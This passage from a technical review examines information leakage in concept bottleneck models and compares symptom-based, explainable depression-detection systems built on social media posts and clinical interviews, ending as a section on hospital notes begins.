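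Probabilities can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and used which side an image fell on as a "concept". With 10 such concepts, the yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 73% accuracy, and the probabilities did so with 83%. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% and 92%, compared with 99% for a network that used the pixels directly. A large weight on "insomnia" in a diagnosis layer is therefore poor evidence that insomnia and depression occur together in the data.

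### Leakage about the diagnosis and between symptoms

A leaky output may carry information about the diagnosis or about other symptoms. Both happened in another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, on synthetic data with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were true. The researchers gave the model labels for only two of the concepts. When those two disagree, as they do half the time, the answer depends entirely on the third, so knowing only those two gives at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Its output for each labeled concept predicted the unlabeled one with an AUC of about 0.75 and the other labeled one with an AUC of about 0.65.

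Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the two kinds separately. Their score for leakage about the task compares how much an output reveals about the diagnosis with how much the true symptom reveals:

task leakage of symptom j = [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

In the insomnia case, it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. The score for leakage between symptoms uses the same comparison for each pair of outputs. Poor sleep and fatigue often occur together, so their outputs should carry some information about each other, and the subtraction is needed to count only the excess.

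These scores can miss leakage because the difference in the numerator equals the leakage of that output minus the information about the diagnosis that the output loses by mispredicting the symptom. An inaccurate insomnia classifier could leak a good deal and still score zero if its errors lose as much information as it leaks.

Parisini and colleagues describe how task leakage might arise in cancer care. A model recommends treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks), but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the list of concepts doesn't include spread, training can cause the output for tumour grade to encode it as well. An oncologist who corrects the grade then also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread.

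### Testing for leakage

The simplest test compares a diagnosis layer that uses yes-or-no symptoms with one that uses probabilities. Higher accuracy with probabilities suggests leakage but does not prove it, because part of the gain may come from real uncertainty about the symptom, which yes-or-no values discard.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) used synthetic data to try to separate leakage from useful information about uncertainty. In one dataset, the concept was easy to predict but irrelevant to the answer, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from leakage. Classifiers reached 86% accuracy with concept probabilities and 50% with yes-or-no values. In another, one of the two classes consisted of points whose concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was a real clue to the class. Accuracy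 was 99.7% with probabilities and 52% with yes-or-no values.

They also tested a compromise that runs the concept predictor many times with a random selection of its neurons switched off, converts each output to yes or no, and averages the results. Accuracy was 50% on the first dataset, as it should be, and 95% on the second. On a third dataset, where uncertainty was a subtler clue, the method reached only 60%, against 99.5% for ordinary probabilities. By the formula above, even the useful uncertainty in the second dataset counts as leakage, since it helps predict the answer beyond what the true concept provides, but Lockhart and colleagues treat it as legitimate. A clinician could reasonably accept "the note is unclear about sleep" as a clue if the screen presented it that way.

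Another test shuffles the symptom labels among the training texts and retrains both parts of the model. If the retrained model still diagnoses better than chance, the symptoms cannot be the reason. The experiment on digits without 4s and 5s is close to this test, because its concept labels also contained no information. Such a result shows that a design can leak, but it does not measure how much the model trained on real symptom labels leaks.

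Information measures address that question directly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the same formula as Ragkousis and Parbhoo and estimates its two entropies separately. This requires true symptom labels for the test cases, and the entropies become harder to estimate as the number of symptoms grows.

A model can be accurate and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of shapes, one with ten times as much weight on the concept labels as the other. Both predicted the concepts and the final answer almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced all the concept outputs with true values, the model with more weight on the labels did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their task-leakage score and this kind of accuracy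 loss ranged from 0.49, on images of skin lesions, to 0.84. They warn that although a loss of accuracy after replacement reveals leakage in an ordinary bottleneck model, the absence of a loss does not rule it out.

### Remedies and what they cost

Putting more weight on the symptom labels during joint training reduces leakage. However, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never fell to zero, and that beyond a certain weight the models learned the final task poorly.

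Using yes-or-no symptoms instead of probabilities is the most direct remedy, but how much it reduces performance varies widely. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured this reduction on photographs of 200 bird species, for which they kept only 45 of 112 concepts, and on tables of intensive care data. The intensive care model predicted whether a patient would recover or die, using standard scores for the failure of six organ systems as concepts. The first three models below used decision trees to predict the answer from the concepts.

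| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on intensive care data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, with probabilities in selected branches | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Probabilities throughout (sequential training) | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 84.4% | 92.7% |

In intensive care, leakage helped little, and most of the gap to the ordinary network remained. On the bird data, it raised accuracy by 9 points. But a more flexible final layer raised accuracy with yes-or-no concepts to 56.1%, so using the concepts better could have helped as much as leakage did.

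With fuller information about the birds, yes-or-no concepts may do almost as well as probabilities. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.3% for yes-or-no concepts and 67.5% for probabilities on the same collection, and the largest gap between the two on its four datasets was 1.3 points. The paper's own model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts but accounts for which ones occur together, reached 72.4%.

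Yes-or-no outputs can also carry extra information. If a classifier wrongly reports insomnia more often in depressed patients than in others, its "yes" carries information about depression beyond whether the patient has insomnia. The random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues also show that a long enough list of yes-or-no values can describe much of the input.

The second row of the table covers the tree-based method of Ragkousis and Parbhoo, which confines leakage to known places. They first train a decision tree on true yes-or-no concepts. At the end of each branch, they check whether the probabilities of the concepts already used on that branch can separate the remaining cases further. They keep the same minimum number of cases in each final group, so any new split must come from the extra information in the probabilities. The reduction in entropy at the split measures the leakage in bits.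 In one example, the yes-or-no concepts could not distinguish two woodpecker species, but a 70% cut-off on the probability of a solid breast pattern could. A user can accept that split or ignore it. The method loses most of the accuracy that unrestricted probabilities would have added on the bird data.

Some designers add concepts instead. Unlabelled outputs, like the tenth output in the Reddit model of Nguyen and colleagues, are meant to capture information that the named symptoms miss. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled output to a model that lacked a third concept. The new output did not reliably learn that concept, and the two named outputs still predicted it with an AUC of nearly 0.7. Adding labelled concepts works better. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured less leakage as they gave their bird model more of them, but someone has to identify the missing concepts and label the data.

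*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that these problems follow from the usual training objective, which rewards each output for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. In the worst case, an output could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. Koh and colleagues correctly wrote that the prediction depends on the input entirely through the bottleneck, but the objective doesn't limit how much information about the input passes through it.

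Their remedy adds the missing penalty. A small function predicts each output from the concept label alone, and training penalises the distance between that prediction and the actual output. This would pull the outputs for all patients with insomnia towards one value and those for all patients without it towards another, so the 0.9 and 0.6 in the insomnia case would converge. If the penalty succeeded completely, the diagnosis could be no more accurate than the named symptoms allow, which could mean a large loss of accuracy when the list of symptoms is short.

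### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are almost never complete and a model limited to its list will usually be too inaccurate for anyone to want. He proposes permitting what he calls benign leakage, which meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the model to keep all the information relevant to the answer that the named concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires the information about each named concept to be in the part of the model that a user edits. To encourage both, he adds to the training objective the error of the final answer when all the named concepts are set to their true values.

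In his main example, a leaky model identifies bird species from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed outputs. It was right 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independently trained, non-leaky model with only the 22 concepts, and the two models predicted those concepts about equally well. For each species, he compared the five bottleneck outputs with the largest weights in each model and found that 4.3 of the five matched on average. Two versions of the non-leaky model that differed only in their random starting point matched on 4.5. He concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

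The overlap is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in a similar way, but it does not show how much of a particular prediction came from the 500 unnamed outputs. The gain of 26 points had to come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. It seems, however, that an incomplete list can fully explain a model's prediction, even though it cannot fully explain the correct diagnosis. A non-leaky model with too few symptoms makes more mistakes, but its symptoms account for every diagnosis it gives, including the wrong ones. A leaky model may correctly diagnose depression in a patient whose listed symptoms do not support it, and the clinician then cannot tell whether the hidden reason is a good one.

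*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts leakage about the task if the designer controls it and the concepts are incomplete, but rejects any leakage between concepts. In a symptom model, this would permit a separate output for "other evidence of depression" but not an insomnia output that rises with guilt.

### How a correct edit can make a prediction worse

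Espinosa Zarlenga's training term concerns the case in which a user corrects every concept, but clinicians are more likely to correct only the one or two symptoms that look wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the model's average error, and they distinguish partial harm, which occurs after some concepts are corrected, from full harm, which occurs after all of them are.

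Correcting only some of the predicted symptoms can make a severity score less accurate, even without leakage. Suppose that low mood and fatigue each add 1 point to the score, and that a classifier often mistakes one for the other. A patient has low mood but no fatigue, so the true score is 1. The classifier outputs 0 for low mood and 1 for fatigue, which also gives 1. If a clinician corrects only low mood, the score rises incorrectly to 2. Correcting fatigue as well brings it back to 1.

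With leakage, even correcting every named concept can make a prediction worse. The proof by Verghese and colleagues uses a model with one named concept and a side channel, an unnamed output that also feeds the final layer. In a clinical version, the true severity score might be 1 point for insomnia plus 3 points for hopelessness, with only insomnia having a named output. The side channel is 0 if the insomnia output and hopelessness match (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The final layer recovers hopelessness by comparing the side channel with the insomnia output.

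1. A patient has insomnia but is not hopeless, so the true score is 1.
2. The model wrongly outputs 0 for insomnia. Hopelessness is also 0, so they match and the side channel is 0.
3. The final layer sees no insomnia and a match, and infers no hopelessness. The predicted score is 0, an error of 1 point.
4. The clinician correctly changes insomnia to 1. The side channel stays at 0, because it came from the text and the old output.
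5. The final layer now sees insomnia and a match, and infers hopelessness. The predicted score is 1 + 3 = 4, an error of 3 points.

The edit was correct, but it changed the meaning of a number the clinician could not see. If hopelessness counted for 30 points, the error after the edit would be 30 points. Verghese and colleagues use this construction to prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

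No one would design such a side channel, and the proof does not show that training tends to produce one. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept outputs alone could guarantee useful corrections, because the final layer matters too. The experiments are a better guide to how often harm occurs. Verghese and colleagues tested bird photographs with 50 named concepts at a time, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Harm was also greater when the named concepts left more of the answer unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

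A second training term penalises every step at which supplying one more correct value raises the error. It reduced the share of harmful orders from 91% to 51% and the average size of the worst partial harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91% overstates the problem, because any rise in average error counted as harm and most rises were small. But an average over many birds can hide large errors on a few, which matters in clinical use because a clinician edits the symptoms of one patient at a time.

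### From images to text

All of these experiments used images, synthetic data or tables of hospital measurements. The definition of leakage and the argument that distance from a boundary carries information both apply unchanged to text. A final layer that combines symptom outputs with hidden information can respond wrongly to a correct edit, whatever the type of input. However, the effect sizes do not transfer to text. A 9-point gap in classifying birds is little help in predicting the gap for depression, which has two possible answers instead of 200 and a different list of concepts.

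Some kinds of leakage are also easier with text than with x-rays, because clinical notes often state the diagnosis. If a note contains "major depression", a language model may raise its insomnia output even if the note never mentions sleep, because the two occur together in its training data. The diagnosis layer would then recover the diagnosis stated in the note, which would appear to have been inferred from symptoms.

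A researcher can test for leakage by taking only texts in which annotators have confirmed insomnia and checking whether the insomnia output still separates patients with depression from those without. A positive result is hard to interpret because yes-or-no labels don't record severity. The model may give 0.9 to patients who lie awake every night and 0.6 to those who do so once a week. Under the formula, that difference counts as leakage if it helps to predict depression, even though it is information about insomnia. Labels that record severity, like the four levels of the PHQ-9, would remove this ambiguity. Without them, a gap between binary and continuous features, such as the one McInerney and colleagues found on hospital notes, could come from leakage, severity, or the model's uncertainty about whether a symptom is present.

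## Experiments on mental health text

Most experiments that put symptoms between text and diagnosis use social media posts about depression. The fullest comparison is still Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study. They built six detectors for the same task, ranging from one that only counts symptom phrases to one that doesn't use symptoms. They tested each on Reddit users from its training collection and from two other collections.

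### Six models on three collections

The positive examples for the symptom classifiers were posts that matched the researchers' search patterns, and most of the useful ones came from 127 mental health forums. The negative examples included deliberately hard cases, such as posts that mention sleep without matching an insomnia pattern, and positive posts in which the researchers had changed "I" to "she". Nine small neural networks learned to separate positive from negative examples using the numerical representation that BERT, a general language model from 2018, computes for each post. The networks learned more than the patterns themselves, since F1 stayed between 0.66 and 0.86 when the researchers trained them on posts that matched one group of patterns and tested them on posts that matched the others.

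The six depression models differ in what the final step receives:

- **Count:** the number of pattern matches in a user's posts, compared with a threshold.
- **Pattern network:** the same matches, which a small neural network weighs across consecutive posts.
- **Symptom scores:** the nine classifiers' outputs for each post, with the classifiers frozen.
- **Symptom vectors:** the classifiers' internal layers, which hold more information than nine numbers but which nobody can read as symptoms.
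- **Tenth output:** the nine scores plus one output with no symptom label.
- **BERT:** BERT's representation of each post, with no symptoms in between.

The RSDD collection has about 9,000 users who reported a depression diagnosis and 107,000 matched controls, and leaves out posts in mental health forums. eRisk2018 has 214 users with a self-reported diagnosis and 1,493 controls, and includes such posts. TRT has 6,805 members of a depression forum and 57,155 users of a general question forum. The table gives the AUC for three of the models.

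| Trained on | Tested on | Symptom scores | Scores plus tenth output | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| eRisk2018 | eRisk2018 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| TRT | eRisk2018 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| RSDD | eRisk2018 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| eRisk2018 | TRT | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
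| eRisk2018 | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Within a collection, limiting the model to symptom scores lowers performance by 0.01 to 0.08. BERT's performance usually drops more when the models are tested on a different collection. When both are trained on TRT and tested on RSDD, BERT falls from 0.98 to 0.66 and the symptom model from 0.92 to 0.78. This is the most favourable of the six transfers for the symptom model. It also performs clearly better than BERT from eRisk2018 to TRT and slightly better from TRT to eRisk2018. The models tie on two transfers, and BERT performs better from RSDD to eRisk2018. Averaged over all six, the symptom model scores 0.83 and BERT 0.80.

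The advantage seems to depend on how the training collection chose its controls. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TRT's controls, who all came from one general forum, let BERT separate the groups by topic or style. Those differences don't help on RSDD, which matches controls to depressed users and removes the mental health forums. RSDD probably offers fewer shortcuts as a result, and BERT trained on it transferred to TRT at least as well as the symptom scores did, though the model with symptom vectors beat BERT by 0.86 to 0.82. On this evidence, a symptom bottleneck mainly protects against a badly chosen control group.

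The symptom model's advantage over BERT is even larger when measured by F1. When trained on TRT and tested on eRisk2018, the symptom model scored 0.41 and BERT 0.15, although their AUCs were almost equal. Labelling every user as depressed would score about 0.22, given the share of depressed users in eRisk2018. BERT evidently still ranked users well but used the wrong cut-off, which a small sample of labelled eRisk2018 users might have fixed.

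The symptom classifiers had also learned from forum posts that the BERT model never received, so extra training data could explain part of the gain. The tenth output is good evidence that the extra data does not explain all of the gain. The model with this output uses the same nine classifiers and the same extra data, and adds one number. Within eRisk2018, the added number raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.94. When the model was trained on TRT and tested on RSDD, it lowered AUC from 0.78 to 0.59, which is not far above chance. The added information was evidently mostly about the collection. However, the model trained on RSDD transferred about equally well with and without the tenth output.

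### What the symptom scores contributed

Nguyen and colleagues also removed one symptom at a time and measured the average drop in F1. Removing self-harm caused the largest drop (0.17), followed by loss of interest and fatigue (0.13 each), agitation or slowing (0.10), low mood and self-esteem (0.09 each), concentration and appetite (0.05 each), and sleep (0.04).

Removing the output for low mood, a core symptom of depression, reduced performance less than removing the output for fatigue. This does not show that fatigue is the better sign of depression, because the model still has the other eight outputs when one is removed, and posts about low mood probably also raise the outputs for self-esteem and loss of interest. Removing an output will also have little effect if its classifier detects the symptom badly.

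The researchers compared which posts most affected each model's diagnosis of one depressed user from eRisk2018. These models were all trained on TRT, and all classified the user correctly with high confidence. The researchers removed each post in turn and measured how far the depression score fell. The two posts with the largest effect on the symptom model's score described feeling depressed, having low self-esteem and wanting life to end. For BERT and the tenth-output model, the top two were complaints about boredom and worries about life after college. The first pair would be much more useful to a clinician. Because the researchers ranked posts by removing them, the comparison shows what each model's score depended on, though only for this user.

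### Thirty-eight symptoms instead of nine

Later in 2022, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search patterns with human annotation and extended the approach beyond depression. Their collection, PsySym, has 8,554 Reddit sentences that volunteers labelled for 38 symptoms of seven disorders: depression, anxiety, ADHD, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and eating disorders. The symptom predictor is a version of BERT trained further on mental health text.

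To discount symptoms that the writer denies or attributes to someone else, the model multiplies three numbers:

symptom feature = relevance × status × subject

Relevance is the predicted probability that the text concerns the symptom. Status is the predicted probability that the symptom is present, rather than denied or in doubt. Subject is 0.9 if the post appears to be about its author and 0.1 otherwise. With a relevance of 0.9 and a status of 0.8, the product of the three is 0.65 for a post about the author's own insomnia and 0.07 for a post about somebody else's.

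The rule for deciding whom a post is about is crude. It treats a post as being about its author if first-person pronouns are at least as frequent as mentions of other people, so it misclassifies "I worry because my sister can't sleep" as being about the author's own sleep. The product is also no longer a probability that the patient has the symptom, because even complete certainty gives only 0.9.

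Zhang and colleagues predicted disorders by feeding the symptom features of a user's posts into the same kind of network that Nguyen and colleagues had used, so the features fully determine the predicted diagnosis. They tested nine disorders, adding autism and schizophrenia to the seven, with 5,624 diagnosed users and 20,981 controls. The average F1 was 57.09 with the reweighted features, 55.46 without reweighting, and 51.46 with BERT's representation of the text. Reweighting accounts for less than a third of the gain over BERT.

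That gain is partly due to a weak baseline. *Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders from Social Media with Two-Stream Psychiatric Experts* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on seven disorders, added a text classifier that weighs words and posts by learned attention. This classifier averaged an F1 of 75.14, compared with 72.31 for the symptom features and 55.18 for the earlier BERT design. The symptom features still did better on depression (81.06 against 74.99), but worse on ADHD, OCD, PTSD and eating disorders.

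Chen and colleagues then built a model with both kinds of input, which reached 86.12. It uses the symptom probabilities to select a user's 16 most informative posts, then bases its diagnosis on the text of those posts and the symptom features of all of them. The symptom outputs therefore no longer determine the diagnosis on their own. Some of the gain comes from other changes, such as learning all seven disorders together.

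### An OCD diagnosis and some doubtful labels

Zhang and colleagues illustrated their explanations with individual users, including one with a diagnosis of OCD. The model detected obsession in a post about hoarding, compulsion in a post about nail biting and bathing, and anxious mood in a post about stress. These three make up the researchers' full list of typical OCD symptoms, and they regard the diagnosis as justified.

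"Explaining Clinical Text Classifiers Through Predicted Symptoms" also uses the symptoms to question the dataset's labels in two other cases. One user had been automatically labeled with autism, an eating disorder and PTSD. The model predicted only autism and found social problems, but no appetite change or trauma-related fear. Another user was labeled only with OCD, but the model also predicted anxiety and found anxious mood and social anxiety.

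These cases show how a symptom output could support or challenge a label, but they are weak evidence that it does so reliably. The researchers chose the cases and did not count how many diagnosed users, or how many controls, have the typical symptoms of the disorder. The count for controls matters a lot when a model searches a long posting history. If a symptom classifier wrongly detects a symptom in 1% of posts, a user with 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one false detection.

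Nobody checked the questioned labels against a clinical record. A person with an eating disorder can easily write 100 Reddit posts without mentioning appetite. The model's disagreement with the label is not further evidence against it beyond the missing symptoms, because the model's diagnosis comes from the same symptom outputs. Even the OCD case is debatable, since the DSM-5 lists hoarding disorder separately from OCD.

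### Whether the data favour symptoms

Both studies identify most of their diagnosed users from the users' own statements. Someone who announces a diagnosis online is willing to discuss mental health in public, and probably describes symptoms more often than a depressed person who never mentions the diagnosis. A classifier's performance on people who disclose a diagnosis may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on people who don't.

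The selection of posts and controls widens the difference. Zhang and colleagues removed posts that announced a diagnosis but kept other posts about mental health, explicitly so that the model could extract symptoms from them. Their controls had never posted or commented in a mental health forum. The two groups would therefore differ in how much they write about mental health even if they were equally healthy. The symptom predictor had a further advantage. The ordinary posts in its training data came from users chosen by the same rule as the controls, so it had already learned to give such users low symptom outputs.

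A text classifier receives the same posts, though, and can exploit the same difference. The results of Nguyen and colleagues do not suggest that keeping mental health posts helps symptom models more. BERT beat the symptom scores by 0.08 on eRisk2018, which keeps these posts, but by only 0.01 on RSDD, which removes them. This comparison is loose because the two collections also differ in other ways. A proper test would run both kinds of model on the same users with and without their mental health posts, which neither study did.

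Such data probably make both kinds of model look more accurate than they would be in a clinic. They also make the explanations seem better than they are, because a symptom predictor is most convincing when the user has named the symptom.

### Similarity to typical symptoms

ProtoDep, a system for Twitter, needs no symptom labels. Mahdavinejad, Monadjemi and colleagues (2024), in *They Look Like Each Other*, asked GPT-4 to write example statements for each PHQ-9 symptom. They averaged the numerical representations of each symptom's statements and created seven slightly different "prototypes" around each average. Training then moved the prototypes closer to real tweets. A tweet's score for each symptom is its similarity to that symptom's prototypes.

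During training, every tweet counts as an example of the symptom it most resembles, even if it is about something unrelated, such as football. The scores are therefore poor estimates of the probability that a symptom is present.

The symptom similarities also do not determine the diagnosis alone. The final weighted sum combines the user's average symptom similarities with the user's similarity to prototype depressed and non-depressed users, which the system computes directly from the tweets. *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on ProtoDep, keeps both kinds of similarity and presents the second as case-based reasoning. A clinician may find it useful to see similar users, but similarity to those users can reflect any information in the tweets, including information that the named symptoms do not cover.

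ProtoDep averaged an F1 of 0.944 on five random samples from one Twitter collection, each with 842 test users, compared with 0.972 for the best earlier model. A variant with a different training objective reached 0.990, but its prototypes no longer represented distinct symptoms. The x-ray models of Koh and colleagues have a similar trade-off.

All these scores are probably inflated. The depressed users had tweeted a phrase such as "I've been diagnosed with depression", and the controls had never used the term "depress", so searching the complete tweet histories for "depress" would separate the groups perfectly.

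Mahdavinejad and colleagues tested parts of the explanation by comparing the prototypes with a list of depression terms that experts had sorted by symptom. Each prototype closely matched its own symptom, but the prototypes for low mood and loss of interest also resembled most of the other symptoms. The comparison did not test any statement about a particular user.

They also checked whether the tweets with the most attention, an internal weighting that some researchers present as an explanation, decided the classification, and found no statistically significant association. Few papers on explainable depression detection report such a negative result about their own system, and it is a good reason to distrust explanations that consist only of highlighted posts.

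The final layer gave large weights to fatigue and loss of interest and small ones to sleep and concentration, much as in the removal experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Mahdavinejad and colleagues suggest that people express sleep and concentration problems in ways that are hard to recognise in tweets. They report the weights without their signs, so a large weight on fatigue could in principle count against depression.

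### Checking symptoms against the posts

A more recent system, *PAT* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), takes its symptom explanations from attention weights. It uses a model trained to rate the severity of depression in single posts, with extra training posts that a language model had rewritten in the style of different personalities. For each user, PAT keeps the 16 posts with the highest ratings and compares them with 21 short statements, such as "I always cry", based on the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory questionnaire (BDI-II). The three symptoms with the highest attention weights become the explanation.

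PAT uses the attention weights to mix the contents of the posts, and the classifier receives the mixture, so the weights affect the diagnosis but do not determine it. They also do not measure whether a symptom is present, because in the standard form of this calculation, the weights for each symptom add up to 1 across the posts even if no post mentions the symptom.

PAT was slightly more accurate than its rivals on three collections of users with self-reported diagnoses.

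| F1 | eRisk2017 (Reddit) | eRisk2018 (Reddit) | SWDD (Weibo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.866 |
| BERT trained on mental health text | 0.629 | 0.658 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 0.632 | 0.658 | 0.712 |

The Reddit test sets contain only 27 and 43 depressed users, so the differences there mean little. The test set from Weibo, a Chinese platform, contains 742. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the posts that PAT had selected, it overtook all the smaller models on both Reddit sets. Selecting posts by their similarity to symptom statements instead of by rated severity lowered F1 on Weibo from 0.866 to 0.812, because similarity can pick out posts that don't describe a symptom. In one of their examples, a post about crying at a beautiful film resembles a statement about crying.

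The researchers checked the explanations by hand, looking for the named symptoms in the posts of 100 depressed users from each of two collections. On Weibo, the posts supported 90.0% of the top-ranked symptoms and 87.3% of the top three. On eRisk2018, a Reddit collection, the figures were 61.1% and 52.6%. Nearly half of the top three symptoms on eRisk2018 therefore had no support in the posts, although the classifier's AUC there was 0.926.

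Even the Weibo figures need a baseline, because low mood and tiredness are so common in depressed users' posts that listing them for every user might also score well. The check also left out users without depression, for whom an unsupported symptom could do the most harm. In one of the researchers' examples, PAT ranked suicide among the top symptoms of a user who was not depressed and had never mentioned it. They suggest that the weight was high because suicide is so important in diagnosing depression. If so, the explanation reflects the symptom's usual importance in the classifier rather than what this person wrote, and a clinician could mistake it for a sign of an emergency.

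### Filling in the questionnaire

A system can avoid a learned diagnosis layer by predicting the answers to a questionnaire and adding them up. Pérez, Warikoo and colleagues (2022) did this for the 21 items of the BDI-II in *Semantic Similarity Models for Depression Severity Estimation*. For each item, their system finds relevant sentences in a user's Reddit posts and compares them with sentences by other users whose answers are known. It predicts an answer from 0 to 3, and the total gives one of four levels of depression.

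The Reddit users had filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the researchers could check every symptom output. On the 2020 test collection, the best version found the right level for 50.0% of users, but only 35.4% of its individual answers were correct. The best earlier system had more correct answers (39.0%) but found the right level less often (37.1%). Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the answers are added up, so a correct overall result does not guarantee that the symptoms behind it are correct, even when the arithmetic is transparent.

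When Nguyen and colleagues tried GPT-3 on depression detection in 2022, with four examples per class, it did worse than their symptom models in every transfer. Language models have since become good enough to score questionnaire items themselves and quote their evidence. HiMA-MDD, by Chen and Peng (2026), in *HiMA-MDD*, does so for the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. It uses the open model Qwen2.5-72B in several roles:

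1. One role matches each question and answer in an interview to the symptoms it may concern.
2. Four "specialists", each responsible for a group of symptoms, score their items from 0 to 3 and cite the answers they relied on.
3. A reviewer checks for unsupported or conflicting scores and may ask for one revision.
4. The program adds up the eight final scores and applies the usual cut-off of 10.

The total is the sum of the item scores, so anyone can check it. If a clinician changes fatigue from 3 to 1, the total falls by 2. It is still a prediction of the person's own PHQ-8 score, not of a clinical diagnosis.

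Chen and Peng tested the system on 56 interviews from E-DAIC, an extension of DAIC-WOZ in which an automated interviewer asks the questions. The system classified 45 people correctly, against 41 for the same language model with a single prompt. The average F1 score across the two classes rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The single-prompt version also scored eight items and added up the scores, so the comparison supports dividing the work into roles but does not test item scores against a direct yes-or-no judgement.

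An optional last step raised the number of correct results to 47. In this step, eight regression models, fitted on 219 other participants, adjust the language model's item scores. The recorded quotations and reasons stay the same, so they may not match the adjusted scores. For example, a clinician could read reasons for scoring low mood at 3 when the total counts it as 2.

Information can also bypass the named symptoms. A separate speech model estimates how depressed a person is from their voice, and HiMA-MDD may use that estimate as evidence for low mood, fatigue, poor concentration and slowed movement. A high fatigue score may therefore partly reflect a general estimate of depression, a form of leakage built into the design. The effect may be small, since removing all voice information lowered the average F1 only from 0.78 to 0.77.

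Chen and Peng present explanations for one participant. The system scored depressed mood at 3, citing a statement about having "hit rock bottom", and feelings of failure at 2, citing statements of guilt and regret. Both scores matched the participant's own answers. This example provides little evidence about the other 55 people, and it doesn't show whether the stated reasons produced the scores.

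### Quotations without scores

*EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also collects quotations by PHQ-9 symptom but, by design, does not score the symptoms. Its system analyses video recordings. A language model sorts passages from the transcript into current symptoms, denials, past episodes and statements about other people, and then makes an overall judgement. Separately, the system compares pauses, pitch, facial movements and head posture with those of people whose labels are known. If the two results disagree, the language model reviews the transcript again. The system accepts the new judgement only if the model reports a confidence above 0.8, and otherwise uses the result from voice and face.

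No fixed rule connects the quoted symptoms with the diagnosis, so a clinician cannot change one symptom and recompute the answer. The final result can even contradict the text. In all three cases that Fu and colleagues present in detail, the reviewer's confidence was 0.8 or lower and the result was determined by voice and face. The instructions also let the model classify someone as depressed based on a mention of a current diagnosis or treatment. Such a mention is reasonable evidence, but a list of symptoms would be the wrong explanation for a classification based on it.

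EDA does have a fair comparison with a direct classifier. On 772 recordings from D-Vlog, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 86.9% when it predicted the label directly and 94.5% as part of EDA. On 1,823 recordings from LMVD, F1 rose from 72.6% to 82.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the text, since the organised analysis of the transcript reached 93.7% and 81.9% without voice or facial data. Asking a model to gather and qualify symptom evidence before it decides may therefore improve accuracy, even if the symptoms do not formally determine the decision. The researchers had used the same collections while developing the system, so the gain could be smaller on new recordings.

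Fu and colleagues also report that EDA's annotations agreed with human judgement 91.02% of the time. That figure covers behaviours in three-second clips, such as long pauses and a lowered head, but not the quotations. A clinician therefore cannot use it to judge how often a passage filed under "loss of interest" really expresses it. One of their cases shows how a passage can be misfiled, since the speaker had lost interest in a single video game.

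## Experiments on hospital notes

Hospital notes are harder to reduce to a short list of symptoms than Reddit posts about depression. One admission can fill many pages, the relevant findings number in the hundreds, and the notes often name the diagnosis outright. The notes are also rarely labeled for every finding, so most of the systems in this section get their concepts from a language model or a keyword rule instead of a symptom predictor trained on annotated examples.

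### Clinicians' questions and a language model's answers

In CHiLL, a clinician writes yes-or-no questions, a language model answers them for each patient, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from the answers. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from 2022. They tested it on four tasks from MIMIC, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital:

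- which groups of diagnoses, such as pneumonia or shock, a patient had
- whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days
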